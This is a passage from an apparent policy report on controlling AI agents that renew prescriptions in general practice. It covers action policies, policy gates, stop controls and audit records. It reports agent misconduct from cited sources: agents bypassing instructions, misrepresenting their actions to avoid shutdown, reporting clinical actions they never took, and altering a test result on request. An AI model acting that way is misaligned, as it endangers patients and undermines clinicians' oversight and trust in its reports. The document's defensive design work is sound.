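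Adding protocols reduces the number of requests that go to a GP, but slowly. Penn went from 6 protocols to 83 over five years, and its EHR vendor estimated that each would take ten hours to build and test. The system handles about 25,000 combinations of drug and dose, of which 4,000 account for 99 per cent of refills. Nobody will write rules for the other 21,000, and none are needed, because a GP who receives those requests is doing only what she did before the practice had an agent.

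### The fields of the policy

A policy should define eligible patients by diagnosis as well as by drug. Ramipril treats both high blood pressure and heart failure, and a rule written for patients with high blood pressure could be wrong for those with heart failure. A family doctor writing for the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) worried that he might approve gabapentin for staff to refill with chronic nerve pain in mind, then find that the rule also covered a patient with seizures and bipolar disorder who was taking it at the wrong rate.

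The policy should define permitted actions narrowly enough that they can be counted. "Issue one repeat of an existing prescription" is an action, whereas "manage repeat prescriptions" is a goal, and an agent pursuing a goal may take steps the practice never intended. Closing a request and filing a letter are also actions, so the policy has to list them.

Limiting what the agent may read protects privacy. To renew ramipril, for example, it does not need notes about a patient's marriage. But an agent that cannot see hospital letters may renew a drug that a specialist has stopped. The policy should therefore list what the agent must read as well as what it may read, and state which source prevails when two disagree.

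Preconditions are facts that must be true before the agent acts, such as a recent blood test, and exclusions are facts that rule the action out, such as pregnancy. An exclusion is logically a negated precondition, but missing information affects the two differently. The agent stops if there is no blood test on file, because the precondition fails, but it carries on if there is nothing on file about pregnancy, even though the patient may be pregnant. For important exclusions, the agent therefore needs a recent answer from the patient.

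Limits reduce the harm from mistakes that other safeguards miss. A maximum dose stops an agent that misreads 5.0 mg as 50 mg from issuing the larger dose. A maximum number of supplies eventually brings the patient back to a clinician. UCSF's standing order, for example, allows only six months of refills for amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug with serious side effects. A daily cap across the whole practice matters more for agents than for nurses, because an agent that misunderstands a rule could affect every patient on the drug in one morning, while a nurse would affect only the patients she saw that day.

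For each escalation, the policy must specify a trigger, a named recipient, a deadline and what happens if the recipient does not respond. If there is no deadline, an agent that cautiously refuses to act could leave the woman in the ramipril case without tablets.

Finally, the policy needs a review date, an expiry date and a named owner who can change or withdraw it, however the law on that person's liability develops. Without these, a policy can go out of date, as Vanderbilt's orders did. The oldest was seven years old, and nobody had reviewed it since its approval. On average, three years had passed since anyone had written or reviewed an order. Together the orders listed 47 discontinued medicines, and one clinic's list of proton-pump inhibitors, a class of stomach-acid drug, included ranitidine, which belongs to another class. A review date is easy to ignore, but on the expiry date the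 agent stops and every request goes to the GP, which gives staff a reason to review the policy.

### The automation scope of practice

Liu and Liu, whose scale from A0 to A4 grades the actions, propose recording an agent's permissions and operating conditions in an "automation scope of practice", named after the legal term for what a licensed profession may do. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* (Pan, Liu and Liu, 2026) explains how an institution would draw one up. The institution divides a workflow into tasks and gives each a provisional tier based on clinical risk, urgency, how easily someone can verify the result and how much the task depends on a physician's judgment. It then checks whether severe or irreversible harm, uncertainty or a risk of bias calls for closer review, and decides who may act, who must supervise and when to escalate.

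Like the A levels, the tiers rise with the software's authority. Tier 0 covers tasks that the institution may not delegate, such as final diagnosis or chemotherapy dosing. Tier 1 is assistive work, including summaries and draft notes, and tier 2 is analysis that a clinician must accept before acting on it. Only tier 3 allows delegated action, such as follow-up scheduling, monitoring reminders and low-risk triage under a protocol. Tasks move to a stricter tier when the patient becomes unstable, data are incomplete or an error would be hard to reverse.

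Renewing the ramipril prescription does not fit clearly into any tier of this scheme. Pan and colleagues list no prescriptions under tier 3, put treatment selection in tier 0, and hold that an AI output cannot by itself commit a patient to action. A practice could argue that the GP selected the treatment three years ago and the agent only continues it. The tiers are examples for local adaptation, so two practices could reasonably classify the renewal differently. The scheme is more useful for deciding which tasks need an action policy than for writing one. For instance, it requires escalation when data are missing, but someone still has to decide which data are required and how old they may be.

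### Policies that software can read

A policy in a Word document has to be translated before software can apply it, and the translation may be wrong. Kumar and Jha (2026), in *The Missing Layer*, propose writing such rules as machine-readable specifications from the start. The same file would supply the criteria for testing the agent, the triggers for escalation and the conditions for a policy gate, which is software outside the AI model that checks each action before it takes effect. After an incident, an investigator could trace the decision to a particular clause, a version and the person who approved it.

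One of their examples is an agent that advises clinicians on doses. Its specification requires every recommendation to cite an approved pharmacology source, keeps one patient's information out of another's session, and blocks any recommendation that conflicts with the patient's allergies or current drugs. It treats free text in the chart as untrusted, because the model could mistake text in a note for instructions. A clinical safety committee owns the specification, and the medical director and the head of information security must sign each new version.

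The example would not be sufficient for an agent that acts, because it does not specify eligible patients, a maximum dose, an escalation deadline or an expiry date. An agent could also satisfy the citation rule by citing an approved source that does not support the dose. Kumar and Jha offer the example as an illustration, and their prototype, for agents that build data warehouses, has no measured results yet.

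The people who understand the subject must be able to write the rules themselves, because a GP cannot meaningfully approve code that she cannot read. Vanderbilt's workable solution was to store its rebuilt rules as coded entries in the EHR and generate a readable document from them, so that clinicians and software used the same version.

### A policy for ramipril

*Management of Refills and Electronic Medical Record in-Basket Messages* lists potassium and creatinine as the tests to monitor in patients on ACE inhibitors, but cautions that not every drug has well-validated monitoring guidelines. Creatinine is a waste product from which laboratories calculate the eGFR, an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter blood. The numbers in the policy below are illustrative, not clinical advice. A real policy should cite the guideline and edition behind each threshold, so that a reviewer can tell when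 the guideline has changed.

The agent may issue one repeat prescription for 28 days of ramipril if all of these conditions are true:

1. The patient is on the practice's register, is aged 18 to 79 and takes ramipril only for high blood pressure.
2. The drug is on the repeat list at no more than 10 mg a day, the dose has been the same for six months, and the new prescription repeats it exactly.
3. In the past 12 months a clinician has reviewed the patient's medicines and recorded a blood pressure below 140/90.
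4. The record contains a potassium result between 3.5 and 5.0 mmol/L and an eGFR of at least 60, both from the past 12 months. Results up to 14 months old are acceptable once, if the agent has already booked a new test.
5. The record shows no pregnancy, heart failure, kidney disease or previous allergic swelling, and no prescription in the past three months for lithium, an anti-inflammatory painkiller or a drug that raises potassium.
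6. With this request, the patient has answered no when asked about pregnancy, new medicines (including those bought without a prescription), illness and hospital visits since the last supply. No unread hospital letter about the patient is waiting.
7. By the practice's count, the patient has no more than seven days' tablets left.
8. The agent has issued fewer than 40 prescriptions under this policy today.

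If only condition 7 fails, the agent refuses the request and tells the patient when to ask again. If any other condition fails, or the agent cannot tell whether it is true, the agent issues nothing and sends the case to the duty GP. The GP must decide by the end of the next working day, or the same day if the patient has three days' tablets or fewer left. If nobody has opened the case an hour before the deadline, the agent alerts a second named GP.

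The agent may read the medication list, diagnoses, test results, blood pressure readings, hospital letters and the request. It may book the blood test and message the patient about the outcome. The policy applies to one tested version of the agent. The practice's prescribing lead owns the policy and reviews it after six months. It expires after twelve months unless the partners renew it.

Suppose the 68-year-old woman's blood test thirteen months ago showed a potassium of 4.4 and an eGFR of 78, a pharmacist reviewed her medicines in June and recorded a blood pressure of 132/78, and she answers no to every question. Only the age of the blood test needs the exception in condition 4. The agent books a test for Thursday and then issues 28 tablets. With the five she has left, these will last 33 days. If she misses the test and asks again next month, the agent cannot use the exception again and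 the duty GP gets the case. Without that limit, she could go eighteen months without a test. If she had mentioned taking ibuprofen for her knee, the GP would have received the case today.

A man of 71 on 2.5 mg meets every condition except one. He collected 28 tablets ten days ago, so he should have 18 left. The agent refuses, tells him he can ask again in eleven days, and gives him the practice's number in case he has lost his tablets or has been taking more than one a day. The agent can safely refuse by itself only because he should have enough tablets, whereas refusing someone with two left would be a clinical decision.

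A 59-year-old man's request to renew his prescription goes to the duty GP. A nurse took his blood three weeks ago, but the result never reached his record, and his previous result is fifteen months old. He has three tablets left, so the GP must decide today. The agent sends the GP the date of the missing sample, the older result and the number of tablets left. The GP can telephone the laboratory, or issue a week's supply and repeat the test. If the policy had required only "no abnormal result in the past year", the agent would have treated the missing result as meeting that condition and renewed the prescription, even though the laboratory might have found a potassium of 6.2 mmol/L.

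### Where written bounds fail

A patient might meet all eight conditions but add to her request that her husband, who used to sort out her tablets, died last month. The policy doesn't cover this, but a receptionist would probably ring her. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* makes a related point about kidney care, where alerts based on fixed thresholds often miss the patient's context. Sending any request with unexplained free text to a person is a better remedy than the usual one of adding a condition after each surprise. If one patient in ten writes a comment, this adds at most ten escalations per hundred requests, many of them for comments that only say thank you. Adding conditions also increases escalations, and the increase grows with each new condition. If each of the eight conditions holds for 97 patients in 100, independently of the others, all eight hold for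 78 in 100 (0.97⁸), and the remaining 22 need a person. Four more conditions, each just as easy to meet, would raise the 22 to 31. In practice the increase would be smaller, because frail patients tend to fail several conditions at once.

Errors in the record are harder to deal with, because the record can meet every condition when the patient does not. A hospital clinic may have doubled the patient's dose on Friday in a letter that has not yet arrived. Even a correct record can change while the agent is working. If the agent reads it at 9:00, waits for the booking system and issues the prescription at 9:40, the GP may have stopped the drug in between. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* calls this a timing problem that arises whenever an agent works asynchronously on a live record. The agent can reread the critical fields just before it acts, which would cause very few escalations. Asking the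 patient to confirm the dose would catch some missing letters, but it would also cause an escalation whenever a patient misremembers. The rule about unread letters would cause few escalations in a practice that files its post daily. With a two-week backlog, it would send many recently discharged patients to the GP, though their drugs are also the most likely to have changed.

Actions permitted by separate policies can also be harmful in combination. Suppose the agent renews a woman's ramipril, an ACE inhibitor, on Monday. On Tuesday she requests naproxen, an anti-inflammatory that is on her repeat list but has been unused since the spring. The naproxen policy covers the risk of stomach bleeding but not the interaction with ACE inhibitors, so the agent issues the drug. Condition 5 would have caught the combination if she had made the requests in the opposite order. Kumar and Jha address this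 problem with invariants, which are conditions that must hold after every action, whichever policy authorized it. An invariant might forbid the agent to leave any patient with current prescriptions for both drugs. It would also trigger for patients whose GP chose the combination deliberately, and each of them would need an escalation, then a recorded exception with its own expiry date.

Two agents may act on one patient without either having access to the other's policy. Suppose a hospital's agent monitors a patient's blood pressure, raises her ramipril to 10 mg under its own policy and sends the prescription to her pharmacy. The practice's agent then renews her old 5 mg prescription. If she follows both labels, she takes 15 mg a day. Kumar and Jha would require that terms such as "current dose" mean the same thing in every specification, and that software check separate teams' rules for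 contradictions before anyone uses them. This helps inside one organisation, but a practice and a hospital would first have to share their policies. Until they do, the practice could give one organisation sole authority over each drug, and have its agent escalate whenever anyone else has changed the prescription. The burden would fall mainly on older patients with several specialists, who also have the most prescriptions to renew.

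The last failure develops over months, as small changes widen the policy. The ramipril policy works, so the practice raises the age limit to 85. Then it adds lisinopril, accepts blood tests up to 16 months old and doubles the daily cap. Each change is sensible, but nobody approves their combined effect. Gradual widening can be appropriate. The California Board of Registered Nursing notes that some medical functions, such as inserting a long catheter through a vein in the arm, have become ordinary nursing work that no longer needs a written procedure. But nurses acquired those functions as a profession, with training. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *Delegation Protocols* (2024), which cover health care in the state's prisons, limit a pilot to six months and to the facilities that started it, and require full committee approval before it begins. Each change to an agent's policy could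 likewise require a new version, which the owner compares with both the original and the previous version. While a change awaits approval, the requests it would cover continue to go to the GP.

Those requests also drive the widening. Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, warn that an agent that reports too much will cause alert fatigue, and they want clinical leaders to review its thresholds. A GP who receives twenty escalations a day and renews nineteen will want looser rules. The owner should look at the twentieth case before agreeing, because the condition that wasted the GP's time on the other patients may be the only thing that stopped the agent from harming this one.

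## Enforcing the policy while the agent runs

The eight conditions of the ramipril policy have no effect until something applies them to each request. The easiest method is to paste the policy into the instructions the AI model receives with every task. This is also the weakest method, because the model can still break the rules.

### Why instructions do not bind a model

A language model bases each step on all the text it has received, not only its instructions. An instruction never to exceed 10 mg makes a 50 mg prescription less likely but not impossible. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, warns that agents may bypass such instructions to achieve their objectives. Text in a record or a message can also mislead an agent.

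*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models as agents on simulated customer-service tasks, with and without a separate program that checked every tool call before it ran. Without the check, the agents made at least 33 calls that the policy forbids. With it, they made none, and they completed about as many tasks as before if the program told them which rule they had broken. The largest of these models had 27 billion parameters, and the leading models probably break fewer rules. But a practice would have to measure that again for each new version, whereas a rule in ordinary software gives the same answer every time.

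Recent designs therefore put the check in a policy gate outside the model. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) connects this to complete mediation, an old principle of computer security. The principle requires software to check every access attempt when it happens, instead of relying on a broad permission granted at the start.

A gate can enforce only the rules that have been turned into code. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) used an 88-rule safety policy for agents that work in medical records. An earlier team had coded 23 of the rules by hand, and the new study covered more by translating the policy automatically. Any rule left uncoded is only an instruction to the agent, so a standard should require the deployer to state which rules the gate enforces.

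### One prescription, step by step

On Monday morning the agent reads the woman's record and books her blood test. It then writes a proposal in a fixed format for one repeat prescription of 28 ramipril 5 mg tablets. The proposal identifies the patient and the version of the policy. The agent cannot write to the EHR, so it sends the proposal to the gate.

The gate first establishes which agent sent the proposal (authentication). Surapani and colleagues stress that this does not settle whether that agent may take this action for this patient (authorization). The gate therefore checks whether "issue one repeat prescription" is among the actions the policy permits.

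Next, the gate checks the conditions, and it should read the facts directly from the EHR. If it relied on the agent's report that the last potassium result was thirteen months old, an agent that had misread the date would pass the check because of its mistake. For the same reason, the gate should take the woman's answers about pregnancy and new medicines directly from the form she filled in. Her blood test is overdue, so the gate also confirms that the new one is in the booking system.

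If every condition holds, the gate allows the prescription. If she had reported taking ibuprofen, the gate would escalate the case to the duty GP. If the agent had asked for 50 mg, the gate would block the proposal and identify the broken rule so that the agent could correct the dose. Sankar and colleagues' program can also search for a similar call that the policy permits. That would be useful for a blood test booked outside clinic hours but dangerous for a dose, because if the policy set only a maximum, the nearest permitted dose to 50 mg would be 10 mg, twice what she takes.

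*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates the component that decides on a request from the one that enforces the decision on the path to the protected action, here issuing a prescription through the EHR. Even a correct decision doesn't protect the EHR if the agent can reach it another way, such as through an old login in the booking system. Approval can also become outdated while a prescription waits in a queue, so the enforcing component has to check the prescription again before the EHR issues it.

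Finally, the gate checks the record to confirm that the prescription exists, because the agent's own report is not sufficient evidence. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents that talk to patients, the weakest agents sometimes reported clinical actions without making the corresponding tool calls. Agents built on the strongest models largely avoided this.

### The agent's account

The gate can identify the agent only if the agent has its own account. A practice might let it use a GP's login instead, because that login already has the right permissions. The EHR would then record the GP as the author of every prescription the agent wrote, and the practice could not cut off the agent without locking out the GP.

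The Australian guidance recommends that each agent have its own cryptographic keys, that systems deny access to any agent missing from a central register, and that no agent be able to change its own permissions. There is no settled technical standard for these controls. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked industry how to tell agents from people and how to link an agent to the person it acts for in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's (2026) *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the outline of a November talk on the institute's next steps.

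Under least privilege, the agent's account has only the access its task needs. The renewal agent's account could read the fields listed in the policy, propose repeat prescriptions, book blood tests and message patients. It could not start a new drug or delete a diagnosis, even if the gate had a fault. Booth and colleagues ask how to set such limits when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. This is less of a problem for renewals, because the policy already lists the actions. The EHR may be a bigger obstacle, because if it offers only a single permission to prescribe, only the gate can stop the agent from starting new drugs.

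The Australian guidance goes further and tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that rules out almost everything described here, because medical records are sensitive. A health regulator that permits agents in primary care would depart from the advice of six national agencies and should explain which safeguards justify that decision.

### Which actions should wait for a person

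A practice can keep an action at A2 by having the agent create a draft order, which the EHR does not send until a clinician signs it. The practice can also let the action go ahead and reverse it later if it was wrong, but the EHR can restore only its own data.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave an example from outside medicine in August. An AI assistant booked gym classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user had not approved this, and the assistant could not reverse it. An agent trying to get one patient an early blood test could likewise remove another patient from a waiting list.

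| Action | What the practice can undo | What it cannot undo | Suggested default |
|---|---|---|---|
| File a hospital letter | The filing, within seconds | Delay before anyone notices a mistake | Delegate for defined types of letter, with a prompt check afterwards |
| Book a blood test | The booking | The loss of the slot to someone else | Delegate |
| Message a patient | Nothing, though a correction can follow | Whatever the patient did after reading it | Delegate fixed wording; a clinician approves advice |
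| Send a prescription | The prescription, until the pharmacy dispenses it | The effect of tablets already taken | A clinician approves it first |

The default should depend on whether an action can be reversed, because that determines whether a later check can still help the patient. A clinician who reviews Monday's work on Wednesday can usually still act on a letter the agent misfiled. If a patient has been taking the wrong dose since Monday, she can stop the tablets but cannot undo the doses already taken.

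By this reasoning, the ramipril prescription should wait for the GP. The woman has five tablets left and the GP is free at one o'clock, so waiting will do her no harm. Delegation starts to make sense when there are hundreds of such requests and some would wait for days. A practice that delegates them relies on the eight conditions instead of a person, so it needs evidence that those conditions are good enough. It could also date each prescription for the following day, which would give the GP an afternoon to cancel it, though the action would still be A3.

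Judging an action only by whether it can be undone can be misleading. Nobody can unsend a text with the wrong clinic time, but a second text can correct it. A misfiled letter can be refiled, but the mistake is hard to notice, so the default for letters is safe only if someone actually checks them in time to act.

### Stopping the agent, and what happens when the gate fails

A stop control should cut off the agent's access. When someone uses it, the gate refuses every proposal and the EHR rejects the agent's credentials, whatever the model does next. Telling the model to stop is less reliable, and the Australian guidance warns that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down.

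Any member of staff should be able to stop the agent, because a receptionist may be the first to hear that three patients have received the wrong tablets. Only the policy's owner should be able to restart it. Stopping the agent leaves work half done. It may have booked a patient's test but not issued her tablets, for example, so staff need a list of every open case.

If the gate fails or cannot reach the EHR, no action should go through, which engineers call failing closed. This prevents unchecked actions, but patients still run out of tablets, so their requests should return to the queue the practice used before it had an agent, with those who have the fewest tablets left at the top.

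If the connection drops after the gate has sent a prescription but before the EHR replies, the prescription may or may not exist. If the agent then tries again, the woman could receive 56 tablets. Each proposal therefore needs a unique number so that the EHR can detect a repeat and ignore it.

Guards can also introduce failures. *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (2026) tested models on clinical tasks in which tools malfunctioned. In one set of tasks, GPT-OSS without a guard produced 62 unsafe outcomes in the 435 cases where it needed to act. Adding the guard eliminated them and raised the model's successes from 519 to 726 out of 732. The guard also eliminated unsafe outcomes for Qwen3.5, but that model's successes fell from 481 to 297. The guard had replaced detailed error messages with generic ones, so the model kept repeating invalid requests and never wrote the required entries. In another set,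 Ministral succeeded more often overall with the guard, but its unsafe outcomes rose from 172 to 307 out of 504. A practice should therefore test the guard and the model together, and count missing entries as well as forbidden ones.

### ClinGuard

In *ClinGuard*, Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026) describe a Duke University system that sits between an AI agent and the EHR. Their worked example is moving a hospital patient to a skilled nursing facility, an American nursing home that provides medical care and rehabilitation. They intend the same design to handle referrals and medication refills.

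ClinGuard has three modules. A pathway engine turns approved steps into tasks in the EHR, a ledger records each decision, and a monitor follows the results and can reduce the agent's authority. A component called the sentinel checks each proposal at five gates, in order:

1. Is the action within the agent's scope, privacy limits and permissions?
2. Does every claim point to source data?
3. Does the proposal meet the policy's prerequisites and avoid its prohibitions?
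4. Is it complete and consistent?
5. What is its risk tier, and does it have a named owner and the necessary sign-offs?

The sequence ends at the first failure. The sentinel can approve a proposal, return it for revision, veto it or escalate it. A ramipril proposal that listed potassium as normal without citing a result would fail at the second gate.

Most of the rules are fixed code. When a rule depends on free text, another program may estimate the answer, but the sentinel treats any estimate with less than 90 per cent confidence as unknown and does not approve the action. For irreversible actions, Wu and colleagues expect a threshold of 95 per cent or more. They have not yet calibrated these figures on a hospital's own data. High-risk orders remain drafts until a clinician signs them. The system blocks the action if it cannot verify the policy version or write to the ledger.

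Wu and colleagues tested speed and fault detection on one workstation, with no live patients. With up to 32 simultaneous users, each transaction took a median of 24 to 28 seconds. The AI model accounted for nearly all of that time, and the checks took about a tenth of a second. The checks therefore add too little delay to justify skipping them for minor actions.

For the second test, they took 200 proposals about artificial patients and 100 based on MIMIC-IV, a research database of de-identified hospital records. They made five faulty copies of each: one lacked a prerequisite, one cited an invented policy, one skipped a required step, one relied on outdated patient information, and one reported unfinished work as complete. A fault counted as caught only if the right check fired on the faulty copy and not on the original. ClinGuard caught 91.1 per cent of the 1,000 faults in the first set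 and 87.4 per cent of the 500 in the second. It caught at least 99 per cent of every type except missing prerequisites, of which it caught 56.5 per cent in the first set and 37 per cent in the second. The original records already lacked a required admission form, which made that fault hard to score.

The checks worked as designed, but Wu and colleagues derived the faults from the gates' own rules, so the results do not show how many real errors ClinGuard would catch. No transaction in the tests reached approval, partly because the records lacked necessary documents. Since a system that approves nothing is useless, however safe, a practice would also want to know how often ClinGuard approves sound prescriptions.

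Wu and colleagues have also not taken the last step of connecting ClinGuard to a commercial EHR so that it can write to the record, and they note that vendors tightly restrict such access. They call the system a proof of concept and do not claim that it improves safety or reduces workload. They plan a randomized trial at Duke, and three of them have applied for a patent on the methods.

### The Clinical Harness

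*Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on errors that arise between steps. Two accurate programs may use different units or assume different kinds of patient, making the sequence unsafe even though each output is correct. The paper therefore divides the work into "skills", each with a card that lists its purpose, patients, inputs, exclusions, evidence and fallback.

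The design has four layers. The first checks inputs and blocks requests that break a safety rule. The second is a register of skill cards, which stops the agent from using an unregistered skill or applying a registered one outside its purpose. The third allows only predefined moves from one step to the next, and the fourth records events and can trigger a restriction or suspension.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the design with nine skills for osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. One skill estimates bone density from a routine CT scan. If the risk is high, other skills assess the diagnosis and the chance of a fracture, and another proposes treatment. A clinician then confirms, changes or rejects the proposal. The treatment skill cannot place orders or adjust doses, so it remains at A1.

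The third layer could also prevent repeated ramipril renewals without a blood test by allowing another supply after a missed test only through the GP.

Xu and colleagues present the Clinical Harness as an architecture, with no software or data, so it is not yet a proof of concept. They describe its nine skills as a specification, not working modules. Evidence from live care is scarce across the field. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 223 studies and found research concentrated in benchmarks and controlled tests. *MedHarnessBench* (2026) provides 342 tasks for measuring control software separately from the model, which could eventually make it possible to compare designs like these.

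### Permitted actions that are still wrong

Suppose a man's eGFR has fallen from 95 to 62 in a year. For eGFR, the ramipril policy requires only a value of at least 60. He meets this and every other condition, so the gate allows his renewal. A GP who saw both results would probably want to know why his kidney function was getting worse.

The practice could add a rule about falling results. Better rules would also catch some other apparent errors of judgement. *ATBench* (2026), a collection of agent failures, includes an agent that marks a patient as positive for COVID-19 when asked to, although the system holds a negative laboratory result. The agent was able to make the update, but a gate that compared the two entries could have stopped it.

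For a hospital letter, however, the gate can confirm that the agent may file letters from the eye clinic, but not whether this letter needs no action. Checking that requires something to read the letter and make the same judgement again. A second AI model could do this, and the Australian guidance suggests using a second agent to check new tasks against policy, but the second model may make the same mistake as the first.

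Test material for prescribing is also scarce. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) has second models judge proposed orders in MedAgentBench, a set of 300 tasks written by physicians. Only three tasks required a medication order, so the study added 15 more, all about replacing magnesium or potassium. For now, a second model should be able to block or escalate an action but not approve one that the fixed rules prohibit. A practice that delegates letter filing to an agent still needs a clinician to read some of the filed letters.

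## What the audit trail must record

The audit trail must record what the agent read, which rule allowed each action and whether anyone confirmed it. A clinician who checks a letter the agent filed last week cannot learn these facts from the letter alone. Many practices already have a log they call an audit trail, because EHRs record who opens each chart. In the ramipril case, that log would show that the agent's account opened the woman's record on Monday morning and created a prescription, but not why it did so.

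### Four records that people call an audit trail

An access log records who opened or changed a patient's record, and when. Practices use it to catch staff who look up a neighbour's test results.

Provenance is the history of one data item, such as which laboratory produced a potassium result and when the result reached the EHR. If the laboratory later finds a fault in its analyser, the practice can use provenance to trace every result from that analyser.

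A decision record states what the agent proposed, the facts and rule it based the proposal on, who or what allowed it, and what happened next. Practices have had little need for such records in their EHRs, because they could usually ask the GP who made the decision.

A technical trace records the AI model's steps. *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (Zhao, Foo and colleagues, 2025) writes each step as y = a(C). The agent takes an action a on its context C, which is all the text and data it is working from, and produces an output y. That output then goes into the context for the next step. A full trace holds every context, action and output, so it can run to many pages for one prescription.

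Suppose the agent issued 10 mg tablets to a woman who takes 5 mg. The access log would show that the agent's account created the prescription. Provenance would show that the 10 mg dose came from an old hospital letter. The decision record would show that the gate allowed it because an early version of the policy checked only the maximum dose. The trace might show that the model had also read a newer letter. A vendor that supplies only one of these records can still advertise "a full audit trail", so a standard should list the contents it requires.

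### The fields of a decision record

The decision record should let someone who was not there work out, a year later, what the agent did and why the practice allowed it. It starts with the patient, the request, the time of the action and the time the software recorded it. The record needs both times because a long gap between them suggests that someone filled in the log afterwards.

The audit trail must also record which versions of the AI model, the software around it and the action policy were in use, because each can change separately. If refusals double on a Friday, the practice needs to know whether the supplier updated the model on Thursday or the prescribing lead changed the policy.

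The audit trail must record the data as they stood when the agent read them. If the agent reads a potassium result of 4.4 on Monday and the laboratory corrects it to 5.4 on Tuesday, Monday's entry must still show 4.4. Otherwise the agent will seem to have ignored a high result.

The audit trail must also record the options the agent considered and the exact action it proposed. For a renewal, the options are to issue, refuse or escalate. An agent that never considered escalating has a different fault from one that considered and rejected it, and the practice would correct each fault differently.

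The audit trail should record the gate's result for each condition separately. Recording only "allowed" would not be enough for the woman's renewal. It depended on the single-use exception for a late blood test, and next month the gate will have to look up whether she has used that exception.

The record should show whether a person responded to the agent's action. For a delegated action, the entry should state that the agent neither sought nor received approval, so that nobody later mistakes the policy owner's signature from September for a review of this prescription. If a person did respond, the entry needs their name, the time, what they saw and what they changed. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, similarly counts a named reviewer with a defined power to intervene as evidence of oversight, but not an organisational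 chart.

The last field is the outcome. The EHR can confirm within seconds that a prescription exists, but the pharmacy may dispense it days later, and a blood result may also take days to arrive. The audit trail records each of these events as a new entry with the same request number.

### Refusals, escalations and inaction

If the agent logged only the prescriptions it issued, the log would omit two of the three patients who tested the ramipril policy. The 71-year-old man who asked eleven days too early might really have lost his tablets. The 59-year-old with the missing blood result had three tablets left, so if nobody opened his case until Wednesday, the practice would need to show when the agent handed it over and to whom.

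The total number of refusals also matters. A practice that has issued 600 renewals without a complaint cannot judge its agent until it knows whether the agent turned away five patients or two hundred. Logging blocked proposals also gives the practice early warning that the agent has changed. For example, an update might make the agent propose 50 mg of ramipril six times in one morning, and the gate would stop all six before any patient came to harm.

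Inaction is harder to log because no event triggers an entry. One remedy is to open an entry whenever a request or letter arrives and to require a closing entry, so that anything still open after its deadline goes on a list for staff. Recall work doesn't start with a request, so the agent can instead record a result every night for each patient on the register, including "not due" and the date of the next test. If a practice has 10,000 patients and the agent records 9,998 results one night, it has skipped two people.

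### The ramipril renewal in FHIR

FHIR, HL7's standard for passing health data between systems, already has two record types that can hold most of this information. *Resource AuditEvent* defines a record of who did what, where, when and why. *Resource Provenance* defines a record of how a piece of health data reached its current state. In both, "agent" means any person, organisation or software that took part, so a GP can be an agent too.

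The table shows a complete entry for the imagined renewal, with the date and numbers filled in. The gate writes the outcome as a second AuditEvent after the EHR responds.

| Field | Entry | Place in FHIR |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Repeat request 8841, received 09:02 | `AuditEvent.basedOn` |
| Patient | Patient 20417 | `AuditEvent.patient` |
| Time | Decision on 7 December 2026 at 09:14:05, recorded 09:14:05 | `AuditEvent.occurredDateTime`, `AuditEvent.recorded` |
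| Event | Issue of one repeat prescription | `AuditEvent.code`, `AuditEvent.action` |
| Software | Renewal agent 3.2 with AI model version 14 | `AuditEvent.agent.who`, `Provenance.agent.who` |
| Authority | Delegated by Dr Shah, prescribing lead | `Provenance.agent.onBehalfOf` |
| Policy | Ramipril renewal policy, version 1.2 | `AuditEvent.agent.policy`, `Provenance.policy` |
| Data seen | Potassium 4.4 and eGFR 78 (5 November 2025); medicines review and blood pressure 132/78 (16 June 2026); diagnoses; medication list; five tablets left; the patient's answers, all "no"; no unread letters; blood test booked for 10 December | `AuditEvent.entity.what`, `Provenance.entity.what` |
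| Options considered | Issue, refuse, escalate to duty GP | `AuditEvent.entity.detail` |
| Proposed action | 28 tablets of ramipril 5 mg, one a day | `AuditEvent.entity.what` |
| Gate result | Allowed. All eight conditions met, condition 4 by its single-use exception; 12 prescriptions already issued today, limit 40 | `AuditEvent.entity.detail` |
| Human response | None requested, none given | `AuditEvent.entity.detail`; no verifier in `Provenance.agent` |
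| Outcome | At 09:14:07 the EHR confirms prescription 66120 | Second AuditEvent, `outcome.code`; `Provenance.target` |
| AI label | Present on the prescription | `meta.security` |

FHIR has no dedicated element for the options considered or for the result of each condition. Both fit into `entity.detail`, which holds name-value pairs, but two vendors could choose different names for the same fact. A national standard would therefore have to specify the names as well as require the fields.

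Most elements of a FHIR AuditEvent are optional. An entry must contain a code, the recording time, at least one participant and the source of the report. A valid entry can omit the patient and the policy, so a vendor can comply with FHIR and still leave out most of what an investigator needs.

HL7 expects every system involved in an event to record it, even if this creates duplicates, and treats missing or conflicting entries as a sign of a security problem. Comparing these records gives a practice an easy and powerful check. If the EHR lists 32 prescriptions from the agent's account on a day when the gate lists 31, one prescription reached the EHR without passing the gate.

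A newer specification, HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR*, requires a short code, AIAST, on any data that AI has produced or altered. The code does not show how much the AI did or whether a clinician checked the result. A Provenance record can add the model's version, its instructions, the data it received and any human reviewer. HL7 gives an example that lists software as author and a clinician as verifier. The Provenance record is optional, but a clinical standard should make it compulsory for delegated actions, because with only the code, the woman's next doctor would know that AI had been involved but not how.

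The specification is a working draft for version 1.0.0. HL7 wrote the ballot version for FHIR Release 4, but the current release is 5. A draft of Release 6 renames some AuditEvent elements, so a practice that expects to keep its logs for years should store the FHIR release number with each entry.

### Recording the action before it happens

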